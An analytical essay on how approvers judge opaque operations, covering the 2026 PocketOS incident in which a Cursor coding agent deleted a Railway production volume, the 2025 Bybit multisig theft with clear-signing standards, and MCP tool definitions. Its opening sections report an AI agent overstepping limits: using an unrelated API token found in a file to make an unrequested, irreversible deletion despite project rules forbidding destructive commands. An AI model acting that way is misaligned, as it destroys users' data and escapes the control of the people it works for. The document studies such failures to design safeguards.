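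PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, puts the deletion on the afternoon of Friday, 24 April, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. Some coverage points to 25 April, the date on a post by Crane that Jacobs (2026) reproduces in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the storage where a service keeps its data). It then searched for an API token, a secret string that authorises whoever sends it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

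The agent sent the request from a shell with `curl`, a general program for making web requests. The content was a typed operation in GraphQL, a language for APIs in which the server defines the operations it accepts and the types of their arguments:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The published version cuts the identifier short. No person approved this call, because the agent did not ask Crane and Railway's API carried out any authenticated request without confirmation. We therefore can't tell from the incident how well an approver would have done, but the call is a real example of the kind approvers have to judge.

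### What the call left out

A Railway project can contain several environments, such as staging and production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. The deletion call identifies only the volume, not the environment. In the source code of Railway's command-line program, by contrast, the request to detach a volume from a service includes identifiers for both.

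When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the identifier. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Still, a human approver could easily have made the same guess, since the task was in staging and nothing in the call indicated otherwise.

The call did not mention backups either. Railway's documentation described the operation in one line, which warned that it would permanently delete "the volume and all its data". The same page lists backups under a separate heading, with their own delete operation, so a reader could reasonably conclude that deleting the volume would leave them intact. The warning about backups was on a different page, *Backups*, where a list of caveats includes the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

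The call also ran immediately, because Railway's API lacked the delay that its web dashboard had. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind and received an email with a restoration link.

Another customer had found this out eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes two volumes attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. The customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one and picked the one that held the production data. Checking the identifier's type could have stopped Atlassian's script, but it would not have stopped this deletion, because both identifiers belonged to volumes. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and pointed to the one-line warning in the documentation.

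Even people inside Railway may not have expected this behaviour. When Crane reported the deletion publicly, Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

### Two accounts of the loss

Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He said that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and that PocketOS's newest recoverable copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing some recent customers who were no longer in PocketOS's database.

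Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Besides the backups that customers configure, Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, whether or not the customer has asked for any. The deletion had cascaded to the backups, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway recovered the database with all of PocketOS's data.

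Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Descriptions of three months of records as permanently lost, such as the one in Jacobs, are therefore out of date. PocketOS and its customers still lost several days to emergency work.

The two accounts mostly fit together because Crane described the copies he could reach and Railway described one he could not see. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. He reports that Railway now also delays deleting backups, which suggests that the original call had started deleting them rather than just hiding them.

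A caller could see neither the off-site copies nor the cascade. An approver who knew about the copies might have thought the call less dangerous, but could hardly have relied on them, because Railway itself was unsure about them for more than a day.

### The server's rules behind a name

The missing facts all concerned what the server does with the call. The name `volumeDelete` did not indicate that the deletion cascaded, that the API and the dashboard differed, or that the call's behaviour changed after the incident. All three are common in other software.

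Cascading deletions often make sense, since a backup schedule is useless without its volume and a subscription needs a customer to charge. But the caller names only the top-level object. According to Stripe's *Delete a customer*, the request takes only the customer's identifier. It permanently deletes the customer, immediately cancels any active subscriptions and removes the stored card details. Someone who approved the call to remove an apparent duplicate could end a paying subscription, and the customer would have to provide their card details again.

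Stripe's `cus_` prefix does not help here, because the approver already knows the object is a customer and needs to know what depends on it. The documentation can give the rule, but the approver must look up this customer to see whether it has no subscriptions or twelve.

General knowledge of how deletion works is a poor guide, because services choose opposite rules about whether deleting one thing also removes what is linked to it. Buttondown, a newsletter service, warns that deleting a subscriber does not cancel their Stripe subscription. An approver who assumed it did could leave someone paying for a newsletter they no longer receive.

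On Railway, deleting a volume also deleted its backups, but deleting a service leaves its volume in place. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes removing an old database service after moving it to another region, then finding that the volume remained, unattached and still incurring charges.

Operations with the same name can also behave differently depending on where someone starts them. A Railway employee, replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, explained that dashboard deletions had long had a grace period, while PocketOS's request called an operation without one. An approver who had learned from the dashboard that deletion was reversible would have been wrong about the API, and experience with the product would have made that mistake more likely.

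Railway's command-line program was a third interface. In the older version of Railway's code, the program displays "Are you sure you want to delete the volume" with the volume's name, and the default answer is no. If the user agrees, and enters a security code where the account requires one, the program sends the same `volumeDelete` request as the agent did. The prompt doesn't mention the environment, the backups, or the lack of an undo period. It would have slowed down a hasty user without correcting a mistaken belief about what the deletion would do.

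In a later version of Railway's program, the option `--yes` skips the confirmation question. The built-in help includes `--yes` in its example of deleting a volume, and the program will not delete a volume without it when no person is at the terminal. An agent that runs commands on its own would therefore have to add `--yes`, and no one would see the question.

After the incident, Railway changed `volumeDelete` to wait 48 hours before deleting a volume, but kept its name, argument and reply the same. In August 2026 the user meirelon called it on the leftover volume, received `true`, and saw the volume still listed. meirelon tried other routes, repeated the deletion and then reported a fault. Railway's automated support account replied that the deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. meirelon accepted this and suggested that the success message mention the waiting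 period, which would have ended the attempts after the first instead of the fifth.

alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, had the same trouble that month. This user tried the API, the dashboard and the command line, then attached the volume to a new throwaway service and deleted the service. After all that, the user asked Railway's staff to destroy the volume directly and begged them not to touch a similarly named one that held live data. The change made each deletion safer, but the unchanged reply led people to attempt more deletions, near data they wanted to keep. An AI agent that took the reply for a failure could do the same thing much faster.

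As with a changed default, a validator could not have detected this. If Railway removed the delay, every approval policy written with the delay in mind would still allow the call.

### What a soft delete does to the risk of approval

Before the change, an approver who allowed the wrong `volumeDelete` call could not reverse the decision. A soft delete lets the owner judge the call again after seeing its effect. Crane would very probably have used that chance, and even a one-hour delay would have been enough, because he contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes of the deletion.

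Crane also asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving a text message. Typing the name is a weak barrier because an agent can look it up. A message to a person's phone is stronger, but that person still needs to know what the volume contains. Crane's example of a missing warning, "this volume contains production data", would have given them that information.

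The two remedies also affect existing customers differently. Abdelwahab says automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out a request as soon as they have authenticated. Requiring confirmation would break scripts that delete volumes unattended. A soft delete lets those scripts keep working, though the storage stays in use for two more days.

The protection depends on somebody noticing the deletion in time. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, and a company may take months to notice that a rarely used archive is gone. Railway emails the owner a restoration link. But meirelon pointed out that a volume attached to no service doesn't appear in the dashboard, so an owner who overlooks the email can't see or cancel the deletion there.

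A soft delete also covers only the operations the provider has built it into. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a database volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour grace period applied to deleting the old volume but not to wiping it. "Delete" and "wipe" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, so an approver would have to know Railway's usage to see that wiping is now much riskier.

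### Whether predefined tools prevent such events

After the incident, Railway began delaying the deletion of volumes and backups, and promised to make clearer what each token can access when a customer creates one. It also encouraged customers to connect agents through its Model Context Protocol server instead of directly through the API. Abdelwahab claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through this server, because it offers only tools that Railway has predefined.

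A fixed list of tools can give protection if it omits the dangerous operations. An earlier, experimental version of Railway's server did that, and its description stated that it had no destructive actions "by design". The current list in Railway's documentation is much longer. The hosted server has no tool named for deleting a volume, but it offers `delete-service-backup`, `drop-database-index` and `restore-database-to-time`. A version that customers can run on their own machines includes `remove_volume`. That version first returns a preview and then requires the argument `confirm: true`, which an agent can supply unless the client stops to ask a person.

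Two of the hosted tools have fixed names but open-ended effects. `railway-agent` passes a plain-language request to Railway's own AI agent, which decides what to do. `accept-deploy` applies whatever changes are waiting in the project, whether they add a service or remove a database. An approver who sees either name knows less about the outcome than one who sees `volumeDelete`.

Railway's security advice is more cautious than its claim. The company tells users to review destructive actions before approving them and, where possible, to avoid using the server in critical environments. The server marks such actions as destructive, and clients that act on the marks will ask for confirmation, so the safeguard depends partly on software that Railway does not control.

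Customers' reports since the incident are mixed. In May, danniel-porto (2026) wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's agent had erased a volume while investigating a crashed database. Railway's automated support account replied that the screenshots showed the removal as "Discarded", so the data should still be there. If so, the review step worked, because Railway's agent only proposes destructive changes and a person has to apply them. danniel-porto did not confirm this in the thread.

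*Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) describes a July incident in which the user asked the same agent to set up a new service with its own database. By the user's account, the agent created the new database but connected the service to the production one, which the service then overwrote. The user had no backup, and Railway declined to restore the data. The harmful step was a wrong value in the new service's settings. Nobody had called a deletion tool, so neither a list of destructive tools nor a 48-hour delay on deletions would cover this case.

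The claim also doesn't cover what PocketOS's agent did, which was to call the bare API from a shell with a token instead of choosing from Railway's list. Predefined tools confine an agent only if it has no other way to reach the same server. Connecting a client to Railway's server through OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access, helps because the customer chooses which projects the client can reach and no long-lived token has to be stored in a file.

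### The credential and the agent's decision

Hidden server behaviour was arguably a secondary cause. The agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential it should not have used. With a narrower token, the server would have refused the call, however badly Railway had named or documented it. Jacobs also puts the agent's production-level access first in the chain of failure.

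Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing had warned him of this. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it can perform. If Crane had needed to manage domains in production, a token limited to production could apparently still have deleted the volume there.

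The agent's decision is harder to excuse, because Crane's project rules and, as far as he could tell, Cursor's own instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are advice, and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the API. He also cites Cursor's advertised guardrails against destroying production environments. To stop this call, such a guardrail would have had to detect `volumeDelete` inside the text passed to `curl` and determine that the identifier belonged to production, which the text didn't show. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

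The objection explains why the agent sent the call. It explains less well why the call did so much damage, since antjanlaban lost a production database through the same operation while deliberately deleting a volume. Asking Crane for approval also might not have been enough. The word "delete" might have made him look up the volume, and then he would have refused. But if he had taken the volume for a leftover from the staging task, he could have approved the call without seeing anything wrong.

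Railway's main fix left both causes in place. If the same agent found the same token and sent the same call today, the server would still accept it, but PocketOS would have 48 hours to recover its volume and backups.

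## Bybit, 2025: a payload its signers could not read, and the clear signing standard that followed

On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion after three authorised signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of its own wallets. The signers could not read what they were signing. No AI agent took part, and unlike the deletion at Railway, which went ahead without an approver, this transaction required three people's signatures.

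Bybit held the money on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. People use a smart contract by calling its functions. Each call contains calldata, a string of bytes that encodes the function and its arguments. A multi-signature wallet is a smart contract that holds money and releases it only after a set number of people have signed the same transaction. Signers usually keep their keys on hardware wallets, small devices with their own screens. The key never leaves the device, so malware on the computer can't sign anything by itself.

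Safe supplied Bybit's multi-signature wallet. Attackers had altered Safe's website to display the transfer Bybit intended but pass a different transaction to the signers' devices. The substituted transaction ran at 14:13:35 UTC, according to Verichains' *Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hot Wallet Exploit*. The attackers then withdrew 90 USDT (a token tied to the dollar) as a test, followed by 401,346.76 ether, Ethereum's own currency.

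Accounts differ on what the devices displayed. Marc (2026), in *What Blind Signing Actually Means*, writes that each one showed only a hash, which reveals nothing about what the data means. Marc co-founded Candide, which makes an app for checking transactions on a second device. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, leave the question open because some hardware wallets would have displayed the transaction's fields, though the fields would not have helped much.

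### The call, field by field

Rivas and colleagues decoded the transaction and also gave an example of an ordinary transfer through Safe:

| Field | Ordinary transfer | What the signers approved |
|---|---|---|
| `to` | the receiving wallet | `0x9622…7242`, a contract written by the attackers |
| `value` | 60,000 ether | 0 |
| `data` | empty | 68 bytes |
| `operation` | 0 (call) | 1 (delegatecall) |
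| `safeTxGas` | 45745 | 45746 |

Two of the numbers, `safeTxGas` and `operation`, differ by exactly one. The difference in `operation` gave the attackers control of the wallet, while the difference in `safeTxGas`, which concerns the computation allowed for the transaction, was harmless.

The 68 bytes of data, broken into lines, were:

```text
a9059cbb
000000000000000000000000bdd077f651ebe7f7b3ce16fe5f2b025be2969516
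0000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000
```

The first four bytes are a selector, which Ethereum software computes by hashing a function's name and argument types. This selector belongs to `transfer(address,uint256)`, the function that standard Ethereum tokens use for sending. The next line is an address and the last is an amount, so the payload decodes to a transfer of zero tokens to `0xbDd0…9516`. A signer who had decoded it would have seen an odd but apparently harmless transfer.

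A selector identifies only a name and some types, and every contract supplies its own code for the function. Rivas and colleagues also decompiled the attackers' contract. Simplified, its `transfer` did this:

```python
def transfer(to, value):
    storage[0] = to
```

It moved no tokens. It wrote the address into slot 0, the first numbered place in a contract's storage, and ignored the amount.

A delegatecall runs the target's code on the caller's storage, which here was the storage of Bybit's wallet. An ordinary call would have used the storage of the attackers' own contract, and Bybit would have lost nothing. The wallet was a proxy, a small contract that stores another contract's address in slot 0 and runs that contract's code. The "transfer" overwrote that address, which replaced the code that controlled the wallet, including its signature checks. The attackers could then take the money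 without the signers' approval.

A validator would have accepted every field, because the target was a genuine address, the data was a string of bytes, and 1 was a permitted value for `operation`. A signer who noticed the 1 might still have signed. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit had deliberately used a delegatecall on 14 January to move some mETH tokens, so the value could have looked normal. Like the deletion mode in Atlassian's script, it was dangerous only in combination with its target.

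One remedy is to remove the dangerous option. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends disabling delegatecall, or making a signature valid only for one specific target contract. Rivas and colleagues would have preferred a wallet contract built for Bybit that could only send ether and tokens. This is equivalent to leaving a destructive tool off an agent's list, and it would have worked without the signers reading the payload. However, Bybit would have needed another way to make its January transfer.

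### Why labelled fields were not enough

Ethereum already had a standard for readable messages. EIP-712 (an EIP is a numbered proposal to change or extend Ethereum) gives every field of a message a name and a type, so a wallet can display `to`, `value` and `operation` on separate lines instead of a hash. Safe's signers sign messages in this format. However, it makes only the outer message readable. It labels `data` as bytes, without indicating that those bytes are themselves a call with a function and arguments.

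Rivas and colleagues put the intended transaction and the altered one side by side in MetaMask, a popular software wallet. The screens differed slightly, but both were full of hexadecimal. They judged the two easy to confuse, and Bybit's signers did not have both versions to compare.

The payload at Bybit was short, but many are much longer, and even a person who could decode the data in those would have little chance of reading it all. In the research forum thread *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, GCdePaula (2025) posted a picture of a hardware wallet displaying the 54th field of a Safe transaction for its owner to check, with more fields still to come. The message that Safe's signers sign has only ten fields, so the device had probably split the contents of one of them into many pieces.

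*ERC-8213*, a proposal discussed below, compares how three devices display another Safe transaction, which lets a lending service take some tokens and then deposits them there. A GridPlus device needs three screens like the one pictured to show the data, and a Trezor needs eight. A Ledger device stops before the end. One wrong character anywhere in those screens could send the money to someone else.

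Even short fields can be hard to interpret. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* gives an example of a token swap as EIP-712 would display it:

```text
amountOut: 800000000
amountInMax: 800000000000000000000
path: [0xa0b86991c6218b36c1d19d4a2e9eb0ce3606eb48,
       0x6b175474e89094c44da98b954eedeac495271d0f]
```

The article explains this as buying 800 USDC with DAI, both dollar tokens. But the first address in the path, which should be the token the user pays with, is USDC's, and the second is DAI's. Read literally, the request offers up to 800 trillion USDC for less than a billionth of a DAI. A security company published the example, and the error is almost invisible because the amounts have no units and the addresses have no names.

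Function names alone don't fix this either. Developers usually publish their contract's ABI, a list of functions and argument types similar to a tool's input schema, which wallets can use to decode calldata. But Collins (2026) points out in *Blind Signing* that a developer may call a function anything, so a function named `deposit` could withdraw money. In the 2024 theft from the lending service Radiant Capital, seeing the function's name would have been enough to warn the signers. According to the research firm Four Pillars, they approved a call to `transferOwnership` that their Ledger devices could not decode. At Bybit, decoding would have produced the misleading name "transfer".

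The same difficulty affects people who hold much smaller sums. A Permit message lets a token owner authorise someone else to withdraw tokens. Its fields are all typed and named, but thieves pass it off as a login request. According to Four Pillars, Permit and its successor accounted for 38% of the losses in the eleven wallet-phishing thefts of more than $1 million in 2025.

### How a descriptor produces a readable screen

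Clear signing shows the signer what a transaction means in readable words instead of raw data. Ethereum's wallet makers have settled on ERC-7730 as the format (ERCs are the EIPs that concern applications). Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, proposed it in February 2024, a year before the Bybit theft.

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a descriptor, a JSON file that specifies how to display calls to a particular contract. The contract's developers normally write it, because they know what the arguments are for. The file is separate from the contract, so it can also describe contracts that can no longer be changed.

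Suppose someone sends 100 USDT. The calldata is:

```text
a9059cbb
0000000000000000000000007f3c9a521e084b6d9c47d20b8e6fa13542c8b1d0
0000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000005f5e100
```

A wallet that has only the ABI can turn this into a function called `transfer`, an address and the number 100000000. A descriptor for the same function, adapted from an example by Castillo and colleagues, looks like this:

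```json
{
  "context": {
    "contract": {
      "deployments": [
        {
          "address": "0xdAC17F958D2ee523a2206206994597C13D831ec7",
          "chainId": 1
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "display": {
    "formats": {
      "transfer(address recipient,uint256 amount)": {
        "fields": [
          {
            "label": "Recipient",
            "path": "recipient",
            "format": "addressName"
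          },
          {
            "label": "Amount",
            "path": "amount",
            "format": "tokenAmount",
            "params": { "tokenPath": "@.to" }
          }
        ],
        "interpolatedIntent": "Send {amount} to {recipient}",
        "intent": "Send"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The wallet first checks that the transaction is going to the listed address on the listed blockchain (number 1 is Ethereum itself). It then computes the selector from the function's name and types and compares it with the first four bytes of the calldata. If both match, it decodes the arguments and formats each one. For `tokenAmount` it looks up the token's symbol and number of decimal places, six for USDT, and so turns 100000000 into "100 USDT". For `addressName` it replaces the address with a name if a source it trusts has one, such as the user's own contacts. The result, on the device's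 screen, is:

```text
Send 100 USDT to maria.eth
```

The address check matters most for a case like Bybit's. The attackers' function had the same name and parameter types as a real token transfer, and therefore the same selector. But their contract's address was not on any token's list, so a wallet following the specification could not have described the call as a transfer of USDT.

A descriptor can also shorten what the signer has to read. A developer can hide a field in all cases, or only if its value is on a fixed list, and the wallet should then raise an error for any other value. Another setting replaces a very large spending limit with the word "Unlimited". These features could have cut the eight screens on the Trezor to a few lines, but the signer would have relied on the developer to keep the right ones.

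The swap from Trail of Bits would also have been much easier to judge. Its descriptor takes the token for each amount from the path, so the device would have displayed a maximum payment of 800 trillion USDC, and almost anyone would have refused to sign.

### The launch in 2026 and adoption since

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, took over as steward of the registry of descriptors and launched clear signing as an open standard on 12 May 2026. The Foundation's announcement, *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), cites the Bybit theft and sets the goal of making readable approval the default. The change of steward also had a commercial purpose. Four Pillars argues that Ledger's competitors would have been reluctant to depend on a registry that Ledger controlled.

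Anyone may copy the registry and run their own. The launch also included software libraries and two further proposals. ERC-8176 lets a reviewer publish a signed statement that a descriptor is accurate, and ERC-8213 covers transactions that have no descriptor.

On 7 May, just before the launch, the registry contained 346 descriptors from 44 projects, according to Four Pillars. The projects included Safe, the exchange Uniswap and the issuers of USDT and USDC, so the registry covered some of the most common transactions but only a small fraction of the contracts in active use. Trezor had scheduled full support for the end of the second quarter, but the timetables for software wallets were uncertain.

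The format was still a draft in late November 2026. By then Castillo and colleagues had deprecated its first version and released version 2.1, but as of June, Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* still listed the first version as the one its tools and the registry used. A wallet must reject a descriptor written for a major version it does not support, so during the changeover some users will see raw data even for a contract that has a descriptor.

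### Calls inside calls

Collins demonstrates the new format on a Safe transaction that contains another call, as the Bybit transaction did. Without a descriptor, the signer would see several hundred bytes of hexadecimal. With descriptors for both contracts, Collins's program identifies a Safe operation of the type "Call" and, inside it, a deposit at the lending service Aave. It then prints "Amount to supply: 1000000", although the amount is 1 USDC. Collins's article gives the same bare number as an example of data that is not really readable.

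This works because both contracts have descriptors. When the inner one has none, Castillo and colleagues allow the wallet to display a hash of the inner call. Bybit's signers would then probably have seen something like this:

```text
Sign multisig operation (Safe)
Operation type: Delegate call
Target: 0x9622…7242
Transaction: [hash]
```

Four Pillars thinks the attack could have been blocked if the device had stated the intent of "replacing contract logic". But those words would have had to come from a descriptor for the attackers' contract, and the attackers had no reason to write an honest one. Without it, the device would have shown an unknown target and a hash, and the signers would have had to refuse on that basis. They very likely would have, since they expected a plain transfer of ether to their own hot wallet. The warning will be weaker while the registry covers so few contracts,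 because many legitimate transactions will look the same.

The format has had trouble with nested calls from the beginning. In 2024, lcastillo-ledger acknowledged in *EIP-7730*, the proposal's public discussion, that the format did not distinguish delegate calls from normal ones. A Safe descriptor can display the call type because Safe has a field for it, but other contracts may not have one. alex-forshtat-tbk later replied, asking for a built-in indication of delegate calls and calling the execution of a delegatecall from a contract account "one of the most dangerous things" a user can do.

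The same reply gives an example where each nested call is readable but the whole is still ambiguous. A batch grants an exchange unlimited access to the user's tokens, swaps 100 of them, then revokes the access. If the blockchain treats the batch as one unit, a failed swap cancels everything, but if the steps run separately, it can leave the unlimited access in place. The descriptors of the individual calls would be identical in both cases.

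A contributor to *EIP-7730* raised a related problem with a list of payments. A true-or-false field in each entry determines whether it spends the signer's money or money the contract already holds. If the wallet shows every amount, it overstates what the signer pays. If it shows only the first amount, an attacker can put the real charge in the second entry. The signer needs to see the total they will be charged in each token, but the format had no obvious way to select only the entries that spend their money.

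### Transactions without a descriptor

Some contracts will never have a descriptor because their developers packed the arguments in a custom way that the format can't decode. New contracts also have to wait for someone to write one and get it reviewed. For these cases *ERC-8213* proposes that the wallet display a digest of the calldata:

**digest = keccak256(length of calldata ‖ calldata)**

Keccak-256 is Ethereum's hash function, and the two bars mean that one string follows the other. The signer computes the digest on a separate machine and compares it with the one on the hardware wallet. If the website has substituted a different transaction, the digests differ.

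One participant in the discussion objected that showing people a hash would not help much, because informed consent requires a description in words. The proposal's author answered that the hash lets a technically competent signer confirm the exact bytes without comparing eight screens of them by eye. That is correct, but the signer still needs another way to find out what the bytes do.

The author also questioned how much a description in words would help. A sentence about a token swap must identify the token and the recipient. If it gives their addresses, the signer must again compare hexadecimal strings, and attackers can generate an address that closely resembles the right one. If it gives names, the signer has to trust whoever supplied them.

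The second machine also needs an independent copy of the transaction. As Marc explains, a signer who copies calldata from a compromised website into a reliable decoder gets an accurate explanation of whatever the website supplied. Radiant Capital's signers ran their transaction through a simulator, which showed nothing wrong, while malware sent a different transaction to their devices. At least one of the two copies must come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as the hardware wallet's screen or a colleague's written instructions.

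### Who vouches for the words

A descriptor moves the signer's trust from the website to whoever wrote and checked the description. lcastillo-ledger's discussion includes the question of whether this just means "trust the host". A misleading descriptor could be worse than none, since a signer who sees hexadecimal at least knows that they can't read it. *ERC-8176* gives the example of a technically valid descriptor that hides the amount of a token approval.

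In 2025, according to Trail of Bits, Ledger's security team reviewed each submitted descriptor. Under the new scheme, anyone may submit a descriptor, and independent reviewers attest to its accuracy by signing a hash of the file. Changing the file changes the hash, so the old attestation no longer applies. Each wallet maker decides which reviewers to trust and how many it requires.

This spreads the trust out, but Four Pillars points out that reviewers aren't paid to attest to descriptors, and that two wallets with different policies may display the same transaction differently. Developers can also attest to their own descriptors, so a participant in the discussion of *ERC-8176* suggested that wallets label these descriptors "published by the contract/project" and reserve "verified" for independent review. The distinction would be just as useful for a tool server's statements about its own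 tools.

If a reviewer revokes an attestation, a strict wallet stops using the descriptor and the user sees raw data again. alex-forshtat-tbk objected in *EIP-7730* that people will often sign raw data until descriptors cover almost every contract they use, which could take many years. Until then, removing a hacked contract's description doesn't stop anyone from using the contract. The proposed answer is a third status, "removed - malicious", with an on-screen warning.

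Another participant in that discussion welcomed the effort but said that a description format solves only half of the problem, because the signer's device still needs a way to get the descriptor without trusting anyone. The participant called central registries "honeypots", because an attacker who compromised one could deceive users on a massive scale. *ERC-8283* raises the opposite worry, that if wallets begin to block transactions without descriptors, the registry could become a "bottlenecked whitelist" that limits which contracts people can use. It proposes a registry on the blockchain that anyone can write to, with attestations used to filter the entries. A new project would still need a reviewer whom the wallets accept.

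### Labels that are wrong or become wrong

A correct descriptor can still produce a false sentence if the values inserted into it are misleading. Castillo and colleagues warn of a worthless token with the symbol "USDT", and of a token whose name contains "to vitalik.eth", which makes the screen appear to name a recipient who isn't getting the money. They require wallets to warn users about unidentified tokens and recommend that wallets show full addresses alongside names.

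Honest mistakes can also mislead signers. The specification's table of examples gives DAI six decimal places, but the token has 18. A wallet that used six would display amounts a trillion times too large, and a signer might reject a harmless payment. The reverse error would make amounts look too small, and a signer might approve a ruinous payment.

A description can also become false after a reviewer has approved it, because the contract's behaviour may depend on its stored data or on code that its owner can replace. Railway's users had this problem with `volumeDelete`, whose effect changed while its name stayed the same. In a reply to lcastillo-ledger, PatrickAlphaC gave the example of a function that deposits the caller's money while a stored number equals 1 and steals it otherwise. The descriptor would be accurate when reviewed, but the owner could make it false the next day by changing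 the number.

PatrickAlphaC proposed that each descriptor list the storage slots its wording depends on, along with their values when the descriptor was written. The wallet would read the current values just before signing and warn the user if any had changed. This check takes little work, but an offline device would need someone to supply trustworthy values. The reviewer would also have to find every relevant slot, and a value could still change between signing and execution. The draft did not include this field in late November 2026.

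### Letting the contract enforce the text

GCdePaula proposed that the contract also check the description shown to the user. The contract's developers add a function that turns any request into a sentence. The website places that sentence in the message, the hardware wallet displays it, and the user signs the request and the sentence together. When the request arrives, the contract generates the sentence again from the raw data and checks the signature against it. If the website showed the user a different sentence, the signature doesn't match and the contract doesn't carry out the request.

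The check involves no registry or reviewer, and a false description makes the transaction fail instead of misleading the signer into a loss. The scheme requires extra computation on every transaction, which is expensive on Ethereum itself. It may also require users to sign twice, and the contract must check the exact wording the user saw, so translations take extra work.

Kampela's *ERC*, a 2026 proposal from a maker of hardware signing devices, reduces the computation. The contract stores only a 32-byte fingerprint of the approved display template, and the wallet fills in the template itself. Every call must include the fingerprint, and the contract rejects a call with the wrong one. But Kampela concedes that a malicious contract can commit to an accurate description of its own malicious behaviour. The user still has to know that the contract is the right one, so Kampela relies on lists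 of known contracts that wallet makers, auditors or others maintain. Users must trust whoever maintains these lists, but the maintainers only have to identify contracts instead of describing every function.

Both proposals mainly suit new contracts, because most existing ones can't be given a new function. A descriptor can be written for any existing contract today, which is a strong practical argument for ERC-7730, whatever its weaknesses. *ERC-8283* calls contract-supplied descriptions "completely unsustainable in practice" but doesn't explain why.

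GCdePaula argues that enforcement would have stopped the Bybit theft, because the signers would either have seen a suspicious sentence or signed an innocent one that the contract then rejected. That seems right, but Safe's contract could only have generated a sentence from the information available to it. That information included the request's delegatecall to `0x9622…7242` but not what the code there would do, so the most informative accurate sentence would have been a general warning that another contract was about to take control of the wallet.

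To show more, the wallet would have to run the transaction and check the result. Simulators do this, but Four Pillars describes attackers who change a contract's stored data between simulation and execution, turning a promised payment into a theft. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation described transaction assertions as a possible next step alongside clear signing. Under the proposal EIP-7906 (lightclient, alex-forshtat-tbk et al., 2025), a contract could inspect the changes a transaction had made to balances, storage and code, and reverse the transaction if they broke a rule.

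A rule that a transfer may not alter slot 0 would have undone the change to Bybit's wallet, even with three valid signatures. But if the website supplied the rule with each transaction, the attackers could have left it out. Either the wallet contract must permanently enforce the rule, or the signers must be able to read it on their own devices before they approve the transaction.

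## The Model Context Protocol: what its tool definitions tell an approver

For an AI agent's tool calls, the closest equivalent of an ERC-7730 descriptor is the tool definition that a server publishes under the Model Context Protocol. A descriptor turns a specific transaction into a sentence for its signer, but a tool definition is the same for every call and is meant mainly for the model. The protocol's specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them on its own. Many approvers depend on these definitions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in the protocol's official registry of servers.

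In the revision of 28 July 2026, a tool definition can contain:

- `name`, which is unique on its server
- `title`, an optional name for display
- `description`, an explanation in words
- `icons`, optional images for display
- `inputSchema`, the rules for the arguments
- `outputSchema`, optional rules for the structure of the result
- `annotations`, optional statements about the tool's behaviour

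A tool definition can describe the tool's effects only in its description and annotations. The server publishes both before anyone has chosen a call's arguments, so neither can identify the database that the call would delete.

The specification also recommends that, before running a call, clients "prompt for user confirmation on sensitive operations" and "show tool inputs to the user before calling the server", and that a person always be able to refuse. It words all of these as SHOULD, which marks a recommendation in technical standards, rather than MUST, which marks a requirement. It leaves clients to decide which operations are sensitive.

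The stated reason for showing the inputs is to prevent data leaks. Reading the arguments works well for that, since a person can spot a password in an outgoing message. It works less well for deletions, because a client could follow the recommendation completely by displaying only the opaque UUID and empty options object from the first section's example.

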